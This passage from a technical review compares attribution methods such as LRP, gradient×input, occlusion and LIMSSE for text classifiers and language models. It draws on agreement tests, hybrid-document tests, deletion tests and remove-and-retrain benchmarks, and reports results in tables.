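In 2018 Poerner and colleagues tested attribution methods on networks trained for ordinary tasks, rather than on special networks trained on altered texts to plant a shortcut. They used texts whose labels or grammar indicate where the evidence should be, and looked only at the word with the highest relevance score for the predicted class. A method scores a hit if that word is in the right place, and its accuracy is its share of hits.

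### Documents made of ten unrelated sentences

The hybrid document test splits the test texts into sentences, shuffles them and joins them ten at a time. A network then classifies each hybrid document. If it predicts "electronics", the highest-scored word should come from a sentence originally posted to the electronics group.

The test used posts from the 20 newsgroups corpus and Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative, which gave about 3,000 and 7,500 documents respectively. It excluded any document whose predicted class did not match the class of any of its ten sentences. This removed 14% to 20% of the newsgroup documents and almost none of the review documents.

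The test keeps each sentence intact, which avoids the broken grammar that deleting words produces, although the document as a whole makes no sense. The test is easier on reviews than on newsgroups. The reviews have only two classes, and the network tends to predict the one most of the sentences belong to, so a random word scores a hit about 70% of the time, compared with about 20% on newsgroups.

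The networks were a bidirectional LSTM, a bidirectional GRU, a quasi-recurrent version of each, and a convolutional network. A quasi-recurrent network computes its gates and signals from a few neighbouring words (five here) instead of from the previous hidden state.

### Finding the subject of a verb

In the agreement test, a network reads the words before a verb in a Wikipedia sentence and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. When the prediction is right, the word a method scores highest should be the verb's subject. In "the link provided by the editor above encourages", a method is correct if it scores "link" highest, but not if it scores "editor" highest.

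Poerner and colleagues trained one-directional versions of the four recurrent networks, each with a hidden layer of size 50. The LSTM classified 99.0% of about 1.4 million test sentences correctly. When a network predicts wrongly, a method scores a hit if its top word is a noun whose grammatical number matches the wrong prediction, such as "errors" in "the number of errors is", since that noun may have caused the mistake.

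The table gives the LSTM's results. All methods explain the class score. The column of human-marked words comes from a smaller benchmark described below.

| Method | Reviews | Newsgroups | Human-marked words | Subject | Noun behind an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Gradient×input | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
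| Occlusion, one word | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| LIMSSE | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Word before the verb | – | – | – | 0.66 | 0.25 |

LRP is at or near the top of every column. Occlusion matches it at finding subjects but scores far lower on newsgroups. Differences of one or two points mean little, because each dataset had only one trained network of each design.

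The last row gives a baseline for the agreement figures. Always choosing the word right before the verb gives an accuracy of 0.66, because that word is often the subject. The gradient norm's 0.63 is well above the 0.27 for a random word but below this baseline.

### Why the gradient methods did badly on the LSTM

The norm's lack of a sign, which Poerner and colleagues blame for its poor results, can't fully explain them. The norm has no sign with either network, yet on newsgroups it scored 0.79 with the convolutional network and 0.25 with the LSTM.

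Gradient×input's score also depended heavily on the architecture. On newsgroups it scored 0.89 with the convolutional network, 0.79 with the GRU and only 0.59 with the LSTM. LRP also scored 0.89 with the convolutional network, which fits the proof that the two methods give the same result in ReLU networks. Poerner and colleagues suggest that gradients work better on the GRU because its hidden values stay between −1 and 1, where tanh and the sigmoid are roughly linear.

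They had expected integrated gradients to help the LSTM because they thought large cell values were saturating the tanh. The score rose only from 0.59 to 0.60. They suspect that their 50 steps were too coarse, which is plausible for saturated units, but did not test this.

On the two-class reviews, explaining the probability instead of the class score sometimes helped. For the convolutional network, this raised gradient×input from 0.86 to 0.95. With only two classes, a network can predict "positive" by lowering the score for "negative", and a method that explains only the positive score misses that. LRP and DeepLIFT explained the class score throughout, which may have reduced their hits on the reviews.

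### Removing more words at once

Removing three or seven neighbouring words at a time, rather than one, had opposite effects on the LSTM's results in the two tests.

| Method | Reviews | Newsgroups | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with zeros | 0.74, 0.93, 0.93 | 0.60, 0.74, 0.74 | 0.86, 0.71, 0.63 |
| Omission | 0.85, 0.89, 0.91 | 0.54, 0.72, 0.77 | 0.79, 0.73, 0.66 |

In hybrid documents, a wider occlusion window can remove repeated evidence all at once. The scoring also favours wide windows, because the neighbours that share a word's score usually come from the same sentence and still count as hits, whereas in the agreement test a word next to the subject counts as a miss.

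A wider occlusion window doesn't always help. In the quasi-recurrent GRU, widening it from one word to three lowered accuracy on reviews from 0.71 to 0.61, below the 0.67 from choosing a word at random.

Omission finds fewer subjects than occlusion when each method removes one word. Poerner and colleagues assume that deleting a word disturbs the syntax more than replacing it with a row of zeros. Deleting "link" from the example leaves "the provided by the editor above", while zeros keep a position where a noun could be. But on the LSTM, the difference disappears when each method removes three words and reverses slightly at seven.

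### Scoring words from short snippets

LIMSSE, which Poerner and colleagues introduced in the same paper, adapts LIME to networks that are sensitive to word order. Instead of hiding random words, LIMSSE cuts 3,000 random snippets of one to six consecutive words out of the text and runs the network on each. It then fits a linear model that predicts the class score $s_c(Z_n)$ of snippet $Z_n$ from the words it contains:

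$$\min_v \sum_{n=1}^{3000} \big(z_n \cdot v - s_c(Z_n)\big)^2$$

The vector $z_n$ has a 1 for each word of the text that is in the snippet and a 0 for every other word. The weight $v_t$ is the relevance score of word $t$.

LIMSSE had the best score on newsgroups with all four recurrent networks. Topic words such as "voltage" keep their meaning in a snippet of six words. A version that uses only each snippet's predicted class, without its score, did worse (0.78 instead of 0.83 on the LSTM).

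On subject-verb agreement, LIMSSE did little better than choosing the word before the verb, because a six-word snippet can't contain a longer dependency. In one test sentence, thirteen words separate the subject "information" from the verb "is". LIMSSE highlighted singular nouns regardless of their place in the sentence, since any noun may look like the subject in a short snippet.

### Words that people marked

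The small benchmark consists of 188 newsgroup posts about medicine and electronics. Sina Mohseni and Eric Ragan published it with a list of relevant words for each post. Poerner and colleagues kept the 137 to 150 posts that a given network classified correctly and counted a hit if the highest-scored word was on the post's list.

This test measures plausibility, so it counts "Kolstad", the surname that the annotator left out, as a miss. The test is also small, so LIMSSE's lead of 0.02 over LRP on the LSTM amounts to about three posts.

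The gap between LRP's 0.74 and gradient×input's 0.14 is much too large to be due to chance. Differences between the words people and networks rely on don't easily explain it either. With the GRU, which was about as accurate as the LSTM, gradient×input found a marked word in 80% of the posts. And if the LSTM had relied on words that people overlook, LRP's top words would have to match the human lists by accident.

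### Weights borrowed from a simpler model

Murdoch and colleagues compared the LSTM's word scores with the weights of a linear classifier instead of with human judgement. On the sentiment treebank, the scores from contextual decomposition and integrated gradients correlated best with those weights.

The order changed on Yelp reviews. Cell decomposition had the highest correlation, at 0.56, followed by contextual decomposition at 0.52, integrated gradients at 0.47, occlusion at 0.36 and gradient×input at 0.34. For integrated gradients, Murdoch and colleagues used a sequence of full stops as the baseline, rescaled the scores within each review, and left out about 6% of the reviews because of numerical problems.

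A related test used the treebank's human labels for phrases. Murdoch and colleagues looked for reviews in which a long phrase had the opposite sentiment to the whole review, and measured how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, contextual decomposition reached 0.74, gradient×input 0.61, occlusion 0.58, integrated gradients 0.33 and cell decomposition 0. Gradient×input came second here, although it had the lowest word correlations on both datasets.

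Arras and colleagues objected in 2019 that linear weights don't account for order and context. Their objection also applies to the phrase test, because people's labels for a phrase don't reflect the rest of the sentence. Murdoch and colleagues' LSTM classified 87.2% of the treebank reviews correctly and the linear model 83.2%, which supports the objection because the LSTM must treat some words differently from the linear model.

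### Is the subject really the evidence?

In both of their main tests, Poerner and colleagues infer the right word from something outside the network. A positive review can contain a complaint, and a post about electronics can contain a sentence that would fit any newsgroup. For agreement, they give the counterexample "few if any events in history are". The subject is "events", but "few" is also a reasonable clue to a plural. If the network relies on "few", a method that correctly reports this is marked wrong.

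They conclude that the absolute accuracies should be treated with caution but that comparisons between methods remain valid. This holds only if the bad labels lower every method's accuracy by about the same amount. If the network often relies on words like "few", the most faithful methods lose the most accuracy. That could easily reverse a difference of a few points, but it is unlikely to have produced the gap of more than 50 points between LRP and the gradient norm on newsgroups.

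Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, found a deeper problem with treating the subject as the right answer. They applied a generalised form of contextual decomposition to a two-layer LSTM language model trained on Wikipedia text. This method can isolate the contribution of the subject, or that of the network's biases without the content of any word. They then checked which verb form the network would choose from that contribution alone.

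| Sentence type | Whole network | Subject only | Biases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject, plural noun in between | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% |
| Plural subject, singular noun in between | 92.0% | 100% | 0.0% |

The biases alone almost always favour the singular verb. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that singular is the network's default and that the network predicts a plural only when the input contains evidence for one, mostly in the subject. Word frequency doesn't explain this default, since the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common in the training text.

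If a network works this way, it may predict a singular verb without any one word being the main cause. The agreement test still takes the highest-scored word and counts it as a miss unless it is the subject. Separate accuracies for singular and plural verbs would help, because the subject is much more certain to be the right answer for plurals, but Poerner and colleagues report only combined figures.

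There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, their classifier was a much smaller network trained on a different task, so it may have no such default. Second, contextual decomposition has to divide each gate's output between the words and the bias, and the results depend heavily on how it does so. In simple sentences with a singular subject, the subject's contribution without the biases favoured the right verb 69.7% of the time under one way of dividing and 7.7% under another. Jumelet and colleagues report that their overall conclusion was the same under both.

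### Agreement in larger language models

In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) repeated the agreement test on much larger networks. They compared a three-layer LSTM with 162 million parameters to a quasi-recurrent network and a Transformer.

A language model predicts a whole word, so its output depends on more than grammatical number. After "At the polling station people", the words "polling station" help explain why the next word is "vote", but they don't affect whether it is singular or plural. Ding and Koehn therefore replaced the final layer with one that predicts only number, or only gender for a test on pronouns, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

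They also used a different scoring rule, under which a method passes if its highest-scored noun that agrees with the prediction outscores its highest-scored noun that doesn't. A random ranking passes about half the time. The table includes SmoothGrad, which averages the scores over 30 copies of the text with random noise added to the embeddings. The scores are gradient×input or averages of it, except in the rows for the norm.

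| Network and method | Number, news text | Number, templates | Gender, long documents | Gender, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient×input | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Transformer, gradient×input | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
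| Transformer, gradient norm | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

On the LSTM, gradient×input did worse than chance on all four datasets, and the gradient norm beat it every time. This reverses the order that Poerner and colleagues found. Part of the reason may be the choice of sentences. Ding and Koehn kept only news sentences that contain a noun whose number differs from the subject's and whose verb doesn't directly follow its subject, which removes the easy cases. But that wouldn't push a method below chance. The scores seem to have often had the wrong sign.

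The LSTM was furthest behind the Transformer on the long documents, where the context is usually several hundred words long. Ding and Koehn suspect that gradients fade over that many recurrent steps.

They also tried to measure faithfulness separately from plausibility. In one check, they replaced nouns with others of the same number or gender, such as "nun" with "woman", and correlated the word scores before and after. In another, they trained a shallower copy to imitate the network and correlated the two models' word scores. On the LSTM, integrated gradients was the most consistent method in 9 of 12 comparisons, including all four on the gender templates, where SmoothGrad had ranked the right nouns first more often. When the predicted gender was female, the LSTM's scores on those templates correlated with its copy's at 0.44 for integrated gradients and 0.07 for SmoothGrad. On the long documents,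 gradient×input was slightly more consistent than either.

Consistency is weak evidence of faithfulness, though. A method that scored words only by their position in the sentence would pass both checks perfectly. A copy that gives the same answers may also compute them differently, as Hao's two networks for the letter-order task did.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) included LRP in the comparison again in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. On 29,000 natural sentences, they explained the difference between the scores of the singular and plural verb forms. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scored tokens when the model chose the right form.

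| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, attention weights as constants | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient×input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

LRP gives attention weights no relevance, just as the signal-take-all rule gives none to gates. AttnLRP splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors, so some of it passes through the attention weights. ALTI-Logit also divides up the model's output, but it tracks what each layer adds to the final state.

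The agreement tests no longer give one ranking. The most stable result is that LRP beat gradient×input on every model in both the 2018 and 2025 studies. Whether the gradient norm beats gradient×input depends on the model. The half-and-half rule, which failed on LSTMs trained to add two numbers, did better than signal-take-all on BERT and Llama but not on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues can't yet explain why the model families differ so much. Neither they nor Ding and Koehn tested occlusion, so these studies have no result to compare with its strong one on the small LSTM.

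The labels can be wrong too. Arras and colleagues found that an earlier benchmark labelled the first subject in each sentence as the right answer, even when it belonged to another verb. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small with those labels and 0.81 on their corrected dataset, using a measure based on the subject's rank.

A newer kind of test uses the model's own answer to determine where the highest-scored words should fall. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) gives a language model two passages and tests whether a method ranks a passage's words higher when the answer comes from that passage than when it comes from the other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* applies this idea to several models and datasets. In long prompts, the second-best method overall, labelled FA, often ranked the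 later passage's words higher even when the model took its answer from the earlier one.

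## Tests that delete the highest-scored words

In a deletion test, the tester removes the highest-scored words from the text, runs the network again and records how far its accuracy falls. If the scores are faithful, accuracy should fall faster than when the same number of random words is removed. Unlike the tests with hybrid documents and verb agreement, a deletion test doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand where the evidence in a sentence should be. However, the result depends on how the network handles text with missing words.

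### Removing a few words from the sentiment LSTM

In 2017 Arras and colleagues ran a deletion test on the released sentiment LSTM, using the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words. They scored the words once, on the intact sentence, with the true class as the target. If the network had classified a sentence correctly, they deleted words from the highest score to the lowest, which should make the network misclassify it. If the network had misclassified the sentence, they started with the lowest score. The lowest-scored words should be evidence against the true class, so deleting them should correct the error.

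One test replaced up to five words per sentence with zeros and compared only LRP and the squared gradient norm. Removing words in LRP's order changed the accuracy most in both groups of sentences. The optional LRP setting that redistributes the biases' share did slightly worse than the default.

Arras and colleagues repeated the test in 2019 with more methods. This time they removed one, two or three words and closed the gap, though zeroing the words gave similar results. They then condensed the changes in accuracy into one number per method, in effect

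$$\text{score} = 100 \cdot \frac{\Delta_{\text{method}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}{\Delta_{\text{occlusion}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in accuracy and "occlusion" is the version that records drops in class probability. Random removal therefore scores 0 and probability occlusion scores 100. If random removal cost 20 points of accuracy, probability occlusion 60 and some other method 50, that method would score 75.

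| Method | Correct sentences, highest scores removed | Misclassified sentences, lowest scores removed |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient norm | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient×input | 66 | 31 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute value | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, half and half | −3 | 3 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Occlusion, class score | 96 | 50 |
| Occlusion, probability | 100 | 100 |

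For words that support the true class, signal-take-all LRP, contextual decomposition and both kinds of occlusion did about equally well. The differences among them mean little, since the standard deviations in that column are as high as 16 points. Gradient×input did clearly worse. The other three LRP rules did barely better than removing words at random, as expected from their failure on addition and subtraction.

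The gradient norm scored −18 because it ranks words like "of" lowest. Removing those words does not correct the error, while random removal sometimes deletes a word that caused it.

The scale doesn't show how many sentences changed class, so a score of 97 could reflect a large effect or a modest one. In their book chapter of the same year, Arras and colleagues plot the accuracy itself for up to five removed words, and the same methods perform best.

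Deletion can also help with a single puzzling sentence. The LRP scores for "it never fails to engage us" had suggested that the network ignored "never". When Arras and colleagues shortened the sentence to "never engages us", the network classified it as negative, and it classified "engages us" as positive. So the network can process "never", and "fails" seems to have interfered. The network handled negation less reliably with "must-see", taking account of it in "neither a must-see film" but classifying "never a must-see film" as very positive.

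### Occlusion's head start

Occlusion ranks words by the effect of removing each one, and the test then removes the top-ranked words, so occlusion is almost guaranteed to do well. When the test removes only one word, occlusion has already tried every option, so Arras and colleagues set its score to 100. They describe the method as brute force. LRP's score of 97 is more impressive because LRP never alters the text.

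The head start shrinks as more words go, since occlusion never tried the combinations and can underrate words that repeat each other.

Occlusion and the test can also share an error. If a comma played no part in the original classification but removing it makes the network misclassify the text, occlusion gives the comma a high score, and accuracy falls when the tester removes it. Occlusion then does better on the test than a method that correctly scores the comma as irrelevant. The drop in accuracy doesn't distinguish this case from one in which the network relied on the deleted word.

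The gap between 50 and 100 in the last column has a different cause, which is that class-score occlusion ignores changes in the other classes' scores. Suppose the true class has a score of 2.0 and the network wrongly gives another class 2.3. Removing some word lowers the other class's score to 1.8 and leaves the true class at 2.0, so the network now classifies the sentence correctly. Class-score occlusion gives that word a score of zero because the true class's score didn't change. Probability occlusion gives it a negative score and removes it early. LRP and the gradient methods in the table also explained the class score, so LRP's 49 should be compared with class-score occlusion's 50. One could instead explain the difference between two class scores, but Arras and colleagues did not try this here.

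A deletion test also ignores everything about the scores except their order, so it treats two words scored 0.31 and 0.30 the same way as two words scored 3 and 0.1. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) raises this objection in defence of its own attribution method, which came second and third in deletion tests on two language models and did slightly worse when words were added back. The method spreads relevance over many words, so a little noise is enough to swap words that are next to each other in the ranking. The objection is fair, although it conveniently excuses the method's results.

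### Random sets of words

Ancona and colleagues reached a different verdict on LRP with a test that uses the sizes of the scores. They trained a one-directional LSTM with 64 units on film reviews of up to 500 words, and it classified 87.3% of the test reviews correctly. To measure Sensitivity-n, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ words from a review, replaced each set with zeros, and correlated the drop in the output with the sum of the removed words' scores:

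$$\rho_n = \operatorname{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{t \in S} R_t,\;\; s_c(x) - s_c(x_{\setminus S})\Big), \qquad |S| = n$$

The set size $n$ ranged from one word to about 80% of the text, and results were averaged over a thousand samples. Because a random set contains both important and unimportant words, the test covers all the scores, not only the highest.

The published results are curves. On the LSTM, occlusion and the gradient methods correlated more strongly with the output than LRP did. Occlusion's correlation fell on every network tested as the sets of deleted words grew.

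Arras and colleagues call the LRP part of this result inconclusive, because Ancona and colleagues passed relevance through the gates as ordinary gradients, which breaks conservation by adding extra relevance. An early word can collect more of this extra relevance than a late one, so position distorts the scores. This can change a correlation, whereas making every score too large by the same factor would not.

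Ancona and colleagues had some reason to object to a special rule for products. They objected only that it needs its own implementation, and they wanted methods that anyone could run on an existing model with standard software. They also noticed the problem with gates, since DeepLIFT followed integrated gradients closely on several other networks but not on the LSTM.

So the two teams hardly disagree about the facts. The curves for occlusion, gradient×input and integrated gradients don't involve the disputed step, so the dispute doesn't affect them. Neither team tested signal-take-all with Sensitivity-n, so it is unknown how well its scores would predict the effect of larger deletions, such as removing a hundred random words from a long review.

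### Masking the text in steps of ten percent

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) replaced words with a mask token, highest scores first, in steps of 10% until every word was masked. They then computed the area under the performance curve. A smaller area means that performance fell sooner.

They trained five copies each of a bidirectional LSTM, a convolutional network and BERT on three datasets. In e-SNLI, the network judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two datasets were film reviews averaging 835 words and tweets labelled by sentiment. In all three, people had marked the words that justify the label.

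They tested occlusion with zeros, LIME, and Shapley sampling, which estimates the Shapley value, but not LRP or integrated gradients. For the gradient methods, they reduced each word's vector to one number by taking its mean or its L2 norm. The mean version of gradient×input ranks words exactly as the usual signed sum does, while the norm version discards the sign.

Besides faithfulness, they measured four other properties:

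- agreement with the words that people had marked
- how well a simple regression could predict the network's confidence from the scores
- whether networks with similar internal activations on the same text get similar scores
- whether texts that produce similar activations in one network get similar scores

The table gives the LSTM's results on e-SNLI, film reviews and tweets, in that order.

| Method | Faithfulness (lower is better) | Agreement with people | Consistency across networks | Consistency across texts |
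|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 38.3, 36.2, 37.2 | 0.50, 0.11, 0.71 | 0.66, 0.13, 0.60 | 0.16, −0.17, 0.10 |
| Gradient×input, norm | 38.0, 36.0, 36.8 | 0.51, 0.11, 0.70 | 0.66, 0.13, 0.60 | 0.18, −0.18, 0.09 |
| Gradient×input, signed | 49.5, 43.6, 48.7 | 0.36, 0.10, 0.57 | 0.03, −0.03, 0.39 | 0.14, −0.15, 0.11 |
| Occlusion | 54.7, 45.0, 48.7 | 0.36, 0.09, 0.69 | 0.70, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.36, 0.43, 0.24 |
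| LIME | 51.9, 44.4, 55.0 | 0.43, 0.09, 0.64 | 0.70, 0.18, 0.54 | 0.42, 0.08, 0.21 |
| Shapley sampling | 51.1, 44.1, 54.0 | 0.40, 0.09, 0.61 | 0.66, 0.38, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.23, 0.21 |

Averaging over all five properties, Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient-based explanations are best and occlusion-based ones worst. On the LSTM, the norm of gradient×input averaged 0.82 against 0.61 for occlusion on e-SNLI, 0.69 against 0.59 on reviews, and 0.69 against 0.68 on tweets.

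One might suspect that occlusion lost because of properties that have nothing to do with faithfulness. The LSTM figures don't bear this out. The gradient norm beat occlusion by 9 to 16 points on faithfulness itself. Agreement with people also favours the norm, clearly on e-SNLI and slightly elsewhere. The remaining three properties mostly favour occlusion, which was more consistent across texts on every task and more consistent across networks on two of the three. It also predicted confidence slightly better on e-SNLI and tweets. (Atanasova and colleagues write that occlusion was the most consistent across networks on all tasks, but their own figures show this only for the reviews.)

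This is hard to reconcile with the results for the sentiment LSTM, where the gradient norm scored 35 and occlusion 96. The amount of text deleted may partly explain the difference. Removing three words from a twenty-word sentence deletes 15% of it, but most of the area that Atanasova and colleagues measured lies beyond that point, where a ranking based on single removals may be unreliable.

But the methods' faithfulness results differ more by whether their scores are signed than by whether they use gradients or occlusion. Methods with unsigned scores all get between 36 and 39, and those with signed scores get between 43 and 55. Gradient×input moves from the signed group to the unsigned group when one takes a norm over embedding dimensions instead of a mean. Atanasova and colleagues attribute its worse result with the mean to averaging, which smooths out differences between values. That can't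 explain why occlusion and LIME did just as badly, since neither averages over embedding dimensions.

Signed scores should do well in this test if they are right. Deleting the highest-scored words removes support for the label and leaves the counter-evidence, which should push the network towards a wrong answer. But on tweets with the convolutional network, occlusion, LIME and Shapley sampling scored between 61 and 66, worse than the 56 of the only random baseline the study lists for this task. These methods measure what happens when words are removed, so they should not be worse than chance at predicting it. The set-up may have worked against them, perhaps in how it handled signs or the target class. This is a guess, but it would be unwise to base a case against occlusion on these figures.

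The agreement with human annotators also deserves caution because a good part of it did not depend on what the networks had learned. Atanasova and colleagues repeated the scoring with untrained LSTMs, whose weights were random. On film reviews, the gradient norm agreed with people about as well in these networks (0.106) as in the trained ones (0.108). On e-SNLI, the untrained networks reached 0.41, against 0.30 for a random ranking and 0.50 after training. The trained LSTMs also classified the reviews poorly, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances the classes) of only 0.57.

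### Retraining after every deletion

In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to deal with unfamiliar inputs in tests on images. They remove the highest-scored part of every example in the dataset, train a new network on what is left, and measure its accuracy. The new network has seen damaged examples throughout its training, so a fall in accuracy suggests that information has been lost. As before, they compare the result with random removal.

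ROAR can make a correct explanation look worthless when a text repeats information. For example, in the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a method might correctly report that the network relied on "great". After the tester masks that word, a newly trained network can learn to use "liked" and do just as well.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore recompute the scores after each round, a procedure they call Recursive ROAR. They mask 10% of the words, retrain, score the remaining words with the new network, mask the next 10%, and continue until no words are left. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should score "liked" highest. On synthetic data with 16 input features, four of which carried the same information, only the recursive version of ROAR matched the ideal order of removal.

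They summarise each curve in one number. Let $b(r)$ be the performance after masking a fraction $r$ of the words at random and $p(r)$ the performance after masking the same fraction by score. The number is

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - b(1)\big)\,dr}$$

written as a percentage. It is 0 for a method no better than random masking, and 100 if performance drops at once to the level of a fully masked text. A negative value means that random masking did more harm.

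Madsen and colleagues tested a bidirectional LSTM with an attention layer on eight datasets, with five training runs on each. SST contains the treebank's non-neutral sentences, and IMDB contains film reviews. SNLI has the same kind of task as e-SNLI. Anemia and Diabetes involve diagnosis from hospital records. The three bAbI tasks consist of artificial stories with questions that require one, two and three of the story's sentences to answer, respectively.

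| Dataset | Average words | Gradient norm | Gradient×input | Integrated gradients | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 15.7 |
| IMDB | 181 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 29.8 |
| SNLI | 16 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 36.5 |
| Anemia | 2,267 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 7.6 |
| Diabetes | 2,207 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 66.5 |
| bAbI-1 | 38 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 66.5 |
| bAbI-2 | 96 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 | 75.4 |
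| bAbI-3 | 308 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | 77.7 |

For the gradient columns, Madsen and colleagues take derivatives with respect to a one-hot code, a vector with one entry per vocabulary word, set to 1 for the current word and 0 for the rest. Their gradient×input then equals the usual dot product of the word's embedding with its gradient. Their gradient norm, however, differs from the norm of the embedding's gradient because it includes the derivatives for every word in the vocabulary.

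### Why the order flips between SST and SNLI

On SST, integrated gradients did best and the gradient norm did worst, but on SNLI the gradient norm was the only gradient method that beat random masking. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the task and the model, so nobody can recommend one method for every case.

The two rows aren't on the same scale, though. The SNLI test masks words in only one of the two sentences, and the model can still do well using the other. Performance was 78% on the full input and 67% with every word of the first sentence masked. All the SNLI curves therefore span only about 11 points, and −13.9 corresponds to an average difference of at most 1.5 points from random masking. On SST the range is much wider, from 82% down to 33%. The negative values on SNLI are probably real, since their 95% intervals exclude zero, but the effect is very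 small.

Label leakage may have contributed to these results. Because the scores explain the true label, the pattern of masks can reveal it. Madsen and colleagues give the example of "and", which is slightly more common in positive reviews. If a method scores "and" highly for the positive class but not for the negative class, the tester masks it only in positive reviews. A newly trained network can then learn that a surviving "and" marks a negative review, which raises its performance even though the texts contain fewer words. In the original ROAR, Madsen and colleagues saw signs of such leakage on SNLI with this LSTM. In the recursive version, they saw it mostly on bAbI.

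Using the predicted label would be an imperfect solution. Removing the words behind a wrong prediction tends to help the network, so the result would depend on its accuracy. They argue that leakage can only make a method look less faithful than it is, and suspect that it affects most faithfulness tests that rely on the true label. Leakage should matter less in tests without retraining, such as the one on the sentiment LSTM, because a fixed network can't learn which words tend to be missing.

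The number of words removed per round matters more than Madsen and colleagues' conclusions suggest. In the table, integrated gradients is the best method for the LSTM on IMDB and the worst on every bAbI task. When they masked one word per round, up to ten words in all, it became the worst on IMDB and one of the best on bAbI. Someone choosing a method for film reviews would therefore get opposite advice depending on whether the first ten words or the whole text counted. Madsen and colleagues say the same findings hold either way, which is true in the sense that results vary by task.

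### One network or a whole architecture

Unlike an ordinary deletion test, recursive ROAR trains a new network in every round. Its result therefore describes what to expect from an architecture on a dataset, and can't show whether the scores for one particular network are right, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a network relies on the surname "Kolstad" to recognise posts about electronics, and an attribution method correctly gives that word a high score. Once that word is deleted, a retrained network may do just as well with "voltage". Recursive ROAR accounts for this only if the scores from the new network then point to "voltage".

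Madsen and colleagues also tested neither LRP nor occlusion, two of the three families of methods. They considered methods that need more computation, such as SHAP, impractical because every round requires scores for the whole dataset. The table is therefore mainly useful for comparing gradient methods with each other in LSTMs with an attention layer. The tests without retraining are still the main evidence for comparing the families.

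### Deletion tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent deletion tests mostly use transformers, but *DeepFaith* (2025) includes LSTMs trained on film reviews and news topics. It presents a method meant to produce faithful explanations for any kind of model. For the LSTM on film reviews, occlusion and GradientSHAP, a relative of integrated gradients that uses random baselines, differed by less than 0.04 on each of ten measures. This suggests that the choice between occlusion and an averaged gradient can matter very little, at least on that network. DeepFaith outperformed all its competitors on the reviews and matched the best of them on the news.

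LRP again beat the plain gradient in at least one newer test. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examines 60 cases in which a language model gave a wrong answer, and perturbs the highest-scored tokens until the error goes away. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP, another LRP variant, and 3.7 with the gradient. Both LRP variants led to a fix in every case, while the gradient failed in two. These models use attention instead of LSTM gates, so the result supports the general idea of LRP more than it supports signal-take-all.

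*Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested LSTMs that use sensor readings, rather than text, to estimate how many more cycles a jet engine will run. The data came from NASA's C-MAPSS, a standard set of simulated engines. On the simplest subset, zeroing the highest-scored 20% of readings moved the prediction by about 36 cycles with integrated gradients and 35 with occlusion. On the two subsets with varied operating conditions, occlusion moved it much more than integrated gradients did, by 61 cycles against 42 and 52 against 35. The paper reports no comparison with random removal, so it isn't clear how much the prediction would have moved whichever readings were zeroed.

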